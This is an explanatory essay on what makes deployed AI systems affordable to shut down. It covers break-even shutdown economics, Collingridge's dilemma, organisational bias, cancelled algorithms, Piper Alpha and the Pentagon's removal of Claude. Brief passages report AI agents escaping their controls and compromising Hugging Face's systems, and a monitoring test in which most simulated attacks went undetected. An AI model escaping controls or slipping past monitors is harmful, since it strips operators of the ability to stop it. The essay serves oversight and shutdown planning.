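# Rehearsing AI shutdown: keeping an AI system cheap enough to switch off

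## What makes an AI system affordable to switch off?

Shutting down an AI system means taking it out of use, for a few minutes or for good. Organisations use such systems to answer customers, write software and check documents. Any of these systems may misbehave, be taken over by an attacker or show a fault that nobody noticed at the start, and someone then has to decide whether to stop it. Stopping it requires an off switch, a technical way to halt the system (news reports and draft laws often call this a "kill switch"). It also requires people who are willing to use the switch, knowing what else will stop when the system does.

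Public debate in 2026 was mostly about the switch itself. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that several bills in the US Congress would require one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Brown University, concluded that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a system that had escaped its operator. An ordinary company switching off an ordinary system has a far easier task. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff, in which someone unplugs a cable, "probably technically trivial". Vermeer worries that companies have little incentive to use even such a simple switch, because stopping a system disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. The extent of that harm depends a good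 deal on what the company arranged beforehand.

### An AI agent on a customer desk

An online retailer might use an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, for customer service. The agent reads messages, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and pays refunds up to a limit. It is an AI component, meaning a model, agent or AI feature that does part of the work of a larger service or organisation. The retailer is the deployer, the party that uses the model in its own work, and it rents the model from the developer, the company that made it. The off switch is a setting that stops the retailer's software from passing messages to the model, and anyone on the night shift could change it in seconds.

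Messages keep arriving while the agent is off, and whatever handles them is the fallback. It could be people, a web form with simple rules, an older model or another supplier's model. The fallback was excellent on the day the agent went live, because the 60 people who had answered customers the week before still worked there. Two years later, 50 of them have left. The other ten see only the complaints that the agent passes to them, and they have never used the new order system. The retailer's dependence on the agent, meaning how much work would stop or get worse without it, has grown from almost nothing to nearly total, possibly without anyone there deciding on it. Part of it has become lock-in, which is dependence that is expensive to undo, because the retailer would have to hire and train people, rewrite its procedures and perhaps break a contract.

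In *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for how developers should respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expected the same thing on a larger scale. They argued that dependence gets worse as a model gains users and enters more sensitive work, and that developers will then face more pressure from customers and shareholders to leave it running. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built anything on either by then. Those withdrawals are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do with a system that has been central to its work for two years.

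### Steps short of a full stop

The retailer has milder choices than switching the agent off.

| Step | At the retailer | What customers still get |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent takes 200 conversations an hour instead of 2,000 | The same service, with a queue |
| Restrict a capability | The agent can no longer pay refunds | Everything except refunds |
| Return to an earlier version | Last month's model and instructions come back | Nearly full service, with last month's faults |
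| Suspend | The agent stays off until engineers find the fault | Whatever the fallback can do |
| Retire | The agent goes for good | Whatever replaces it |

O'Brien and colleagues list more options for developers, who can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market or destroy it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to that work, treats these measures as a spectrum and advises developers to combine them as the case requires. The software company MuleSoft already sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

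Most of the milder steps work only if the developer knows what is wrong. Taking away an agent's power to pay refunds does nothing if it is giving out customers' addresses. Going back a version helps only if the fault is newer than that version, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that cannot tell may have to withdraw earlier versions too. In one of their invented incidents, a company considers leaving a model open to a few vetted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Suspension therefore remains the step to use while nobody yet understands the fault.

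### The break-even rule

Suppose a warning about the agent has come in. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the agent keeps running, *H* the size of that harm in money, and *e* the share of the harm that a shutdown would prevent. Let *C* be the shutdown cost, which is everything the retailer loses by switching the agent off.

If the retailer leaves the agent on, its expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it switches the agent off, it pays *C* for certain and still bears whatever part of the harm the shutdown comes too late to prevent, which is *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H* in expectation. Switching off is the cheaper course when

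*C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H* < *p* × *H*

and this simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

The break-even probability, at which the two sides are equal, is *C* / (*e* × *H*). When a shutdown would prevent all of the harm, *e* is 1 and the break-even probability is *C* / *H*.

Weather forecasters have used this rule since the early twentieth century. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European weather centre, describes a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it averts. The user should take it whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1. A council that follows this rule will rightly grit its roads on many nights when no ice forms.

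The shutdown cost itself has two parts. There is a changeover cost *S*, for moving the work to the fallback and back again, and there is an hourly loss *L* for as long as the fallback is doing the work. With *t* hours off,

*C* = *S* + *L* × *t*.

The retailer may or may not have prepared for a shutdown. In either case, it faces a possible harm of $20 million, say from an agent that has been paying refunds to fraudsters and giving out customers' records, and it needs 40 hours to find the fault. If it is unprepared, it has to hire temporary staff overnight and redirect messages by hand, and it loses sales every hour. If it is prepared, it has people who still know the work, a web form that handles the most common requests, and a changeover it has tried before.

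| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Changeover cost *S* | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Hourly loss *L* | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Hours off *t* | 40 | 40 |
| Shutdown cost *C* | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Break-even probability, with *H* = $20 million and *e* = 1 | 10% | 1% |

The figures are imaginary, and a real company might find that preparation halves its costs instead of cutting them to a tenth, but they still help show which costs matter when. Over 40 hours, four fifths of the shutdown cost in both columns is hourly loss, so the quality of the fallback matters more than the speed of the changeover. In a half-hour pause the changeover matters more, since it accounts for $400,000 of the $420,000 the unprepared retailer would pay. A company that expects many short pauses should therefore spend its money on making the changeover easy, and one that fears a long investigation should spend it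 on the fallback.

A late shutdown prevents less harm. If half of the harm will happen anyway, *e* is 0.5 and the break-even probabilities double, to 20% and 2%. If *C* is larger than *e* × *H*, shutting down isn't worthwhile even when the harm is certain. Counting only its own losses, the unprepared retailer would lose less money by accepting a certain loss of $1.5 million than by shutting the system down.

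*H* should include harm to customers and strangers as well as to the company. A company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low and its break-even probability too high. The consequences of a shutdown can also deter a developer. O'Brien and colleagues point to the harm it may do to users, the developer's own losses in money and reputation, and the risk that a cautious company falls behind less cautious competitors. They therefore thought developers might need outside encouragement to manage shutdown well, such as regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives.

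We can use the same rule to choose among the milder steps, because each has its own *C* and *e*. Suppose that removing the agent's power to pay refunds costs $50,000 and would prevent 60% of the harm. At a 3% chance of harm, this step averts $360,000 of expected loss, for a net gain of $310,000. A full shutdown averts $600,000. It costs the prepared retailer $200,000, for a net gain of $400,000, so that retailer should shut the agent down completely. The unprepared retailer would pay $2 million, more than the loss averted, so it should only remove the refund power and rely on the diagnosis being right.

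### Weak warnings and false alarms

At a 60% chance of harm, both retailers switch off their AI systems, and at 0.1% neither does. Preparation changes what they do only when the probability is between 1% and 10%. A fairly good alarm can easily produce a probability in that range, even if the range looks narrow.

A monitor might sound an alarm on 90% of the days when the agent has a serious fault and on 1% of the days when it has none. If serious faults occur on one day in a thousand, 100,000 days will include 100 bad days, which set off 90 alarms, and 99,900 good days, which set off 999. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, which is about 8%, or one in twelve. The unprepared retailer should ignore every alarm, because 8% is below its break-even probability of 10%. Twelve shutdowns would cost it $24 million and prevent one harm of $20 million. The prepared retailer should switch the agent off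 at every alarm, even though about eleven in twelve are false, because the same twelve shutdowns would cost it only $2.4 million.

A company that buys a better monitor without lowering its shutdown cost may gain very little. The shutdown cost determines whether the company acts at all on a weak warning, whereas after a strong warning it affects only how much the company pays.

Current monitors of AI systems are much worse than the imaginary one, at least for the hardest cases. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught only eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. A more sensitive monitor usually catches more but also raises more false alarms, a trade-off that O'Brien and colleagues list among the difficulties of responding to incidents. Mark Nitzberg of the University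 of California, Berkeley, says in Hall's article that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Axios reports that a monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. By design, staff pause the activity when in doubt, even though some alarms will be false. This is bearable only if pauses are cheap. If each one cost millions, staff would be under great pressure to decide before the deadline that the alarm was false.

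A company can estimate *S* and *L* and debate *H* before any alarm sounds, so it only has to estimate *p* when one does. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School whom Hall also interviewed, says that any kill switch depends on companies deciding in advance how they will respond.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, made the classic case for accepting extra effort or expense early so that a decision can be changed later, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's own example was the car, an example the philosopher Croy retells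 in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, so many other things had grown up around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

The same thing has happened to the retailer. On launch day, it could have dropped the agent for almost nothing but had no reason to. Two years later, it may have a reason, but dropping the agent would cost $2 million.

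Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than expecting better prediction to solve the problem. A mistake is easy to correct, in the definition Croy quotes, if people can discover it quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and at little expense. Most of this fits into the break-even rule, where quick discovery raises *e*. Collingridge also used the term "control cost", which Genus and Stirling explain as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and for an AI component that is very nearly *C*.

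Some of the practical remedies for the dilemma also apply to AI systems, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. One remedy is to keep several technical options available, so that no single technology becomes indispensable. Another is to prefer many small units to a few large ones that need special infrastructure, even if the small units are somewhat less efficient. A retailer following this advice might run separate agents for refunds, deliveries and general questions, from two suppliers, and accept the higher bill.

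Collingridge also described a trap, the "hedging circle", in which energy planners built supply to meet generous forecasts of demand, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the forecasts came true. An AI agent at a customer desk could have a similar effect. Because its replies are instant, customers might write more often, until even the original 60 people could not keep up with the messages. A company that plans to go back to its old way of working should check whether the old way could still handle the demand.

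Croy makes a good criticism of this approach. Making a system easy to correct costs money, and nobody can spend the whole budget on it. To decide how much to spend, a company has to know roughly how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge said could not be predicted. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money was wasted. Croy made the more modest proposal that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

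Croy is right that the break-even rule requires every company to guess *p* and *H*. But a company already running an AI component knows more than anyone knew about cars in 1908. It can measure a good part of *C* by switching the agent off for an hour and counting what goes wrong. A low *C* also means the guess about *p* can be less precise, because it lowers the probability at which a shutdown is justified. Any warning that a competent engineer takes seriously will probably meet a threshold of 1%, while someone would have to argue the case for a *p* above 10%.

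### The option to abandon

Economists price this kind of flexibility as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to change course on a project later. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis gives the example of an oil project that costs $104 million. In a year it will be worth $180 million if the oil price rises and $60 million if it falls, with even odds. Discounted at 20%, its expected value is $100 million today. That is $4 million less than it costs, so a company using a standard appraisal would reject the project.

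Then Trigeorgis lets the owner switch the plant to another use, which would be worth $144 million in the good year and $72 million in the bad one. In the good year the owner stays with oil. In the bad year the owner switches and has $72 million instead of $60 million. Option pricing replaces the even odds with weights that it derives from market prices, here 0.4 for the good year and 0.6 for the bad, and discounts at the risk-free rate of 8%:

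(0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 72) / 1.08 = 106.67.

The project is now worth $2.67 million after the $104 million outlay. The option to abandon it has added $6.67 million and turned a bad investment into a good one, even though the owner would rather never use that option.

For the retailer, the "other use" is the fallback, and a good fallback makes the agent a better investment from the first day. Trigeorgis also describes an option to stop for a while and restart, which is especially valuable when switching between running and idle costs little (a small *S* for the retailer). On this view, a firm should be willing to pay a premium for such flexibility, and one way to get it is to maintain relationships with several suppliers.

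The premium worth paying for preparation depends on how likely harm is and how often warnings come. In the imaginary example, at a 3% chance of harm the unprepared retailer leaves the agent on and bears an expected loss of $600,000, while the prepared one switches it off for $200,000, so preparation saves $400,000. At 20% both switch it off, and preparation saves $1.8 million. At 0.5% both leave it on, and preparation saves nothing. If the extra staff, the second supplier and the practice cost $1 million a year, they pay for themselves with three 3% warnings a year or a single 20% one. If a serious warning comes only once in ten years, they cost more than they save, which illustrates Croy's point.

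The comparison with oil has two limits. The oil project's owner can see the market price, but the retailer has to guess *p*. The calculation also assumes that the owner will switch when that is more profitable. An owner who is unwilling to give up the project in the bad year does not gain the $6.67 million from the option.

### Can a shutdown be too cheap?

If each shutdown causes very little disruption, people may switch the system off too often. A nervous manager could stop the agent at every odd message, until customers no longer know what service to expect and staff stop believing the alarms.

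Under the break-even rule, a shutdown isn't worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *H* is less than *C*. Lowering *C* makes more shutdowns worthwhile, so more shutdowns don't prove that anything has gone wrong. It also reduces the loss from a groundless shutdown, which is only *C*. Ten groundless shutdowns would cost the prepared retailer as much as one would cost the unprepared retailer, and a tenth of what it would lose by ignoring one real warning.

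The objection has more force when *C* leaves something out. A developer that counts only its own lost fees will put *C* much lower than its customers would. O'Brien and colleagues warn that withdrawing a model can break applications other companies have built on it, and that in some industries people could die as a result. *C* should include those losses, just as *H* should include harm to strangers.

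*C* should also include lost trust. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the forecasters' rule so that people comply less with warnings as false alarms become more common, and found that the best threshold for a warning can then be higher than the ratio of cost to loss. Suppose the retailer estimates that each false alarm makes its staff a little slower to respond the next time, and that this does $100,000 of damage. *C* rises to $300,000 and the break-even probability to 1.5%. The manager should therefore wait for a somewhat higher probability than first calculated, but still one far below 10%. Keeping the switch expensive would be a crude way to get the same restraint, because it would also stop every justified shutdown when the probability is between 1.5% and 10%.

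## Does dependence make organisations less willing to switch a system off?

The retailer can use the break-even rule to work out when it ought to switch its agent off, but its managers may not then do it. People who worry about dependence on AI often combine two claims: that dependence raises the real cost of stopping, and that it distorts the judgement of whoever has to decide. A manager who leaves the agent on because stopping would cost $2 million may be reasoning well, even though the retailer is in a bad position. But if stopping would cost $200,000 and avert an expected loss of $600,000, leaving the agent on is a mistake.

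A higher shutdown cost raises the break-even probability itself, whereas bias makes managers act at a different probability from the break-even one. Managers might exaggerate the shutdown cost in proportion, treating every lost dollar as three. Or they might add a personal concern, such as the risk that the board will blame them, which stays the same however good the fallback is. Suppose this fear affects their decision as much as a $1.5 million loss to the company would.

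| How managers decide | Unprepared retailer acts above | Prepared retailer acts above |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 10% | 1% |
| They treble the shutdown cost | 30% | 3% |
| They add $1.5 million for personal risk | 17.5% | 8.5% |

If managers exaggerate the cost of a shutdown in proportion to its size, a good fallback solves most of the problem, because three times a small cost is still small. It won't if they hesitate because they fear blame. At the prepared retailer, managers who won't switch the system off unless an alarm is at least 8.5% likely to be right would ignore every alarm from the earlier monitor, which was right about 8% of the time. The retailer would then have paid for a fallback it never used.

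### How stopping becomes expensive

The retailer's staff cuts are an obvious reason the agent is harder to switch off, and the remaining staff may be out of practice. Changes in workflow are harder to notice. At first the agent only answered messages. Then the warehouse began sending a replacement whenever the agent labelled an order "lost in the post", and the fraud team began to rely on its notes. Switching the agent off now holds up the warehouse and leaves the fraud team without those notes, and neither effect appears in the customer-service budget.

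In regulated work, certification can have the same effect. An inspector may approve a procedure that includes the AI component. A company that removes the component is then following an unapproved procedure, and its approval for the old procedure without AI may have lapsed. Contracts can make switching off expensive more directly. A retailer that has promised the shops on its website an answer within two minutes will owe them penalties if it switches off its AI agent and slower humans take over. If it has also promised the developer a minimum yearly payment, it will keep paying for the agent while it is off.

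*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of such connections in 40 cases in which critics had called on an organisation to drop a harmful algorithm. Owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms at the centre of a bureaucratic process, where removing one part meant changing the parts around it, which the researchers call a domino effect. Arkansas officials, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. One person whose hours it had cut wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. That took three years, and when a court ruled against the algorithm, officials scrambled to build a new process and train assessors. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to limit such dependencies from the start and set aside money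 for a back-up plan.

Research on ordinary business software is older and more systematic. In *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, Furneaux and Wade (2017) surveyed 112 senior information systems managers about replacing obsolete systems. Managers were less inclined to replace a system when they saw more risk in doing so. They saw more risk when the old system was complex and when their organisation had invested heavily in it.

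An earlier survey by the same two researchers, of senior decision-makers at American and Canadian organisations, had slightly different results. Managers were more willing to replace a system if its capabilities fell short, if support for it was hard to get, or if it had few technical links to other systems. Heavy investment in a system did not make them significantly less willing to replace it, although the theory and the researchers' own interviews had suggested it would.

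The result on technical links supports the claim about cost, since a system with many links is harder to remove. The results on investment are harder to explain, but they can be reconciled if past spending matters mainly through the risk that managers see in a change. An organisation that has spent a lot on a system usually has a complex one, which may well be dangerous to replace. But a manager who is attached to the system could report the same fear, and researchers can't tell from a survey whether the fear comes from real danger or from attachment. Both surveys also asked about intentions to replace a system, which a manager can consider for months without the pressure of an emergency.

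### Why managers might misjudge the cost

If the retailer spent $5 million building its agent, that money is gone whether or not the agent stays on, so it doesn't belong in the break-even calculation. People tend to count such sunk costs anyway, especially when they made the original decision themselves. In a 1976 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, business students played an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked one part themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. Mark Keil, who studies information systems, later described similar persistence at a company that kept developing a program for its sales staff for more than a decade, though the staff made little use of it.

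Staw's students and Keil's company were putting new money into something that was failing. An organisation that switches off an AI agent with a hidden fault is temporarily giving up something that is useful on most days, so the psychology may not be quite the same. It is probably most similar when the executive who has to stop the agent is the one who dismissed 50 people to bring it in.

Weak alarms make shutting an agent down risky for a manager's career. If one alarm in twelve is real, a manager who obeys the break-even rule will stop a healthy agent eleven times for every time that stopping does any good. Each of those eleven shutdowns leaves a loss in the accounts that is attributed to the manager. The justified shutdown may have no visible benefit, because the harm never happened. A manager who leaves the agent on will usually face no consequences, and after a disaster can point out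 that nobody else stopped it either.

Status quo bias is the preference for leaving things as they are. Keeping the agent on requires no decision, but someone who wants to stop it may have to wake the finance director and defend the choice in the morning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses this default, so inaction leads to a pause.

Some of the forces that keep a system going are hard to classify as either cost or bias. In *Intensifying to Cease*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Rodon Modol and Zafar Nezhad name three from earlier research on old information systems: legitimization, learning and routinization. Over time, a system comes to seem like the proper way to do the work, people get better at using it, and its use becomes a habit. The skill people have built up is a real asset that the organisation would lose by abandoning the system, but habit may only keep people from considering the alternative.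 The researchers also note that far more research covers how organisations adopt systems than how they drop them, which helps explain why there is so little evidence on shutdown.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, came across this kind of reluctance by accident while studying how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers on open-source projects. From August 2025, it had developers list tasks they already planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

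Random assignment caused the problem, because it meant developers might have to do a task without AI. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them that way. Others would not take part at all. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was off limits. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A third compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The median participant had ten years of experience, so most had learned to work without AI.

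*The Next Web* took METR's finding as a sign of dependency and added that "the dependency has outpaced the evidence." METR interprets the finding more cautiously. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and it thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

The finding shows a strong preference that appeared quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about shutdown. The developers lost almost nothing by holding back a task. Nobody had told them that the tool was dangerous, and no employer was weighing a loss of output against a risk of harm. Someone who won't spend 20 hours on work that takes two with the tool, even for $50 an hour, might still stop using it at once on hearing that it was leaking passwords.

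Staff may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's first study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In its later study, developers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true gain is larger, because the tasks missing from the later study are the ones on which AI helps most, but it also warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. If a company asks its staff what they would lose without AI, its estimate of the hourly loss may therefore be much too high, and it may set its threshold too high even if nobody there is sentimental about the system.

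### Public systems that did get cancelled

Organisations switch systems off, including some they have used for years. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) searched news reports and official documents and consulted experts to find automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They found 61 in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America. Of these, 31 were already in use, three were in development and nine had been piloted. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive.

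The most common factor, in 31 of the 61 cases, was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19, and many cases involved several factors. Outside pressure mattered a good deal once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that agencies dropped after putting them into use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and critical or investigative reporting played a part in 17.

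Systems that did not work are prominent among these cancellations, which is a reason for caution. An agency loses little by dropping a tool that does its job badly, so these systems were probably among the easier ones to cancel. Their cancellations provide little evidence about the harder case of a system that does its job well on most days but has one serious fault.

Of the 40 algorithms Johnson and colleagues collected, owners had abandoned 24, most of them by choice. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening child-welfare cases two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, though it had been trying out the tool for four years. When a court or government agency had to force the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they got a settlement.

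One of the 24 cases goes against the claim that dependence prevents withdrawal. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. An official of the association first accused a critic of lying, then retracted the accusation. The association withdrew Tessa even though the staff who might have served as a fallback had gone. Tessa was a stand-alone product that no other process relied on, so its withdrawal fits the domino effect. The case also suggests that public embarrassment can outweigh the loss of a service.

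By contrast, the Australian government spent nearly four years running its "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused people of having been overpaid benefits. Michigan ran a similar system, MiDAS, to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Redden and colleagues report that both continued for years after reviews, press reports and legal challenges had made the damage plain. A simpler explanation than dependence is that the systems shifted the burden of proof onto the people accused, so most of the harm fell on claimants while the agencies expected to recover money. An agency that ignores harm to others will see no reason to stop, even if it depends little on the system.

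These collections can't show how often organisations fail to stop a system when they should. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that someone had paused or cancelled. Johnson and colleagues included 16 that were still running, but they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 isn't the rate at which organisations stop systems. They also suspect that owners had reasons missing from the public sources they used, such as pressure from shareholders. The collections miss cases in which someone inside an organisation raised a concern, managers left the system on and no journalist heard about it.

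### The platforms that went on pumping

An oil platform fire shows what can happen when managers have a working off switch and a very good reason to use it. On 6 July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea, and 167 men died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's oil line had apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms flowed backwards onto the burning one. The oil spilled to the floor below and burned against the pipes that carried high-pressure gas.

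The first explosion came at about 22:00. At about 22:20 the gas line from Tartan burst and released about three tonnes of gas a second, and the platform could no longer be saved. Tartan began to stop its oil flow at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the manager of Claymore did not want to take responsibility for stopping production. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, went through Cullen's report to find out why the decision took so long. It notes that Claymore's operations superintendent had raised the question with the manager several times. Claymore began to shut down only after Occidental's production and pipeline manager ordered it.

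Accounts of the delay stress different causes. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes it to crews who could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. A teaching text from Road Safety Education Victoria blames company pressure to maintain production. Macleod and Richardson point out that the platforms lost contact with Piper Alpha from the first explosions. These causes could easily have worked together. A manager who can't reach the burning platform, and who knows how much the company cares about output, has good reason to wait for someone more senior to decide.

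Waiting 20 minutes also lost most of the benefit of a shutdown. Cullen thought that the gas line from Tartan would probably have lasted longer if the neighbouring platforms had stopped their oil before 22:20, and he was less sure that stopping later would have changed much. Even stopping the oil at 22:01 would not have prevented all the harm. Macleod and Richardson think it would probably have made a difference, but they are almost certain that nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time.

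Lost production at Claymore was small beside what was at stake on Piper Alpha, so a high shutdown cost doesn't explain the delay. Uncertainty explains some of it, because the manager may not have known that Claymore's oil was feeding the fire. Cullen's finding about responsibility suggests that the fixed personal cost in the table above also played a part, and Occidental's order removed that cost. This is a single case, reconstructed afterwards by an inquiry, and it applies to AI only by analogy. A company that runs an AI agent through the night could check whether the person on duty is allowed to stop it without asking anyone.

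### How to test the claim directly

The claim that dependence actually makes stopping more disruptive is better supported. The scramble in Arkansas and the survey result on technical links both fit it, and it doesn't depend on a theory about how managers think. The claim about bias rests on decisions in a classroom, a survey of perceived risks and an accident with several causes. It is probably true of some managers, but how much bias adds to the effect of the real disruption is unknown.

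An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would give several hundred managers the same description of an AI agent, with a possible harm of $20 million and a shutdown cost of $200,000, except that half would read that the agent handles 10% of the company's messages and half that it handles 90%. Each manager would then say how likely the harm would have to be before they stopped the agent. By the break-even rule, everyone should answer 1%, so a clearly higher figure from the 90% group would be bias from dependence. Another group, given a shutdown cost of $2 million, would show how strongly managers respond to real cost. The researchers could also tell some managers that they had approved the agent themselves, as Staw did with his students. But the managers' own jobs would not be at stake, so the experiment would probably miss much of the career risk.

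A study of real companies would need a record of every serious warning, including those after which the system stayed on. For each warning, someone would have to record at the time how likely the harm seemed, what would be lost in a shutdown, who had the authority to order one and how long the decision took. Serious warnings are rare, so the study would need many companies. It would also have to allow for heavily used systems tending to get better monitoring and more senior attention. Forced withdrawals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, can help show what is lost when a system is switched off, but they are a poor guide to willingness to switch it off when the people who rely on it have no say.

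A supplier with many business customers could test this by offering a ready-made fallback to a random half of them. If the customers with the fallback paused their agents more often after the same alarms, the disruption from pausing had been holding them back. If they waited just as long as the others, companies in their position should change who decides on a pause before they consider buying a better fallback.

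## What happened when AI systems in use had to be withdrawn?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, three organisations withdrew AI models that people were still using. The US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic disabled its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with a government order. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a successor, then brought it back within days because users protested.

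Government orders forced two of these three withdrawals, and the third was a product decision. None of the organisations found a danger in its own system and decided to stop it. The cases mostly show what people lose when a model is withdrawn and how long they need to replace it.

### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the summer of 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But in February 2026 Claude was still the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Staff could use the other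 three companies' models only on unclassified systems.

A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent, and as having no connection to weapons.

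The tool was harder to remove than it might sound because people had built a lot around it. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The military was using Maven in its war with Iran. Staff had also built their own agents to search large amounts of data.

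Senior officials seem to have noticed this dependence almost by accident. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine. But Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, began to worry about what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next raid. He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and later described a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

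The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced on 27 February that the company was a supply chain risk, made the formal determination on 3 March, and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported from internal memos that the deadline then moved.

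| Date of order | Who gave it | Claude to be gone by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth, in a public post | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies, in a second memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

Paperwork took up some of the time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version of Davies's order, which was less than a page long. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative.

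#### Delay, Excel and recertification

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. In interviews that Air Force Times carried in March, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. One official called the change wasteful but said people were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. In some cases, people had gone back to using Excel for work that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

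Most of this can be explained without bias. A programmer halfway through building a workflow loses work by stopping, and removing Claude early would have been a waste if a settlement had followed. These people also didn't believe they were leaving something dangerous on. One IT contractor, who said the department's career IT staff hated the decision, called Claude the best of the available models. Staff who thought Claude was leaking secrets might have behaved quite differently.

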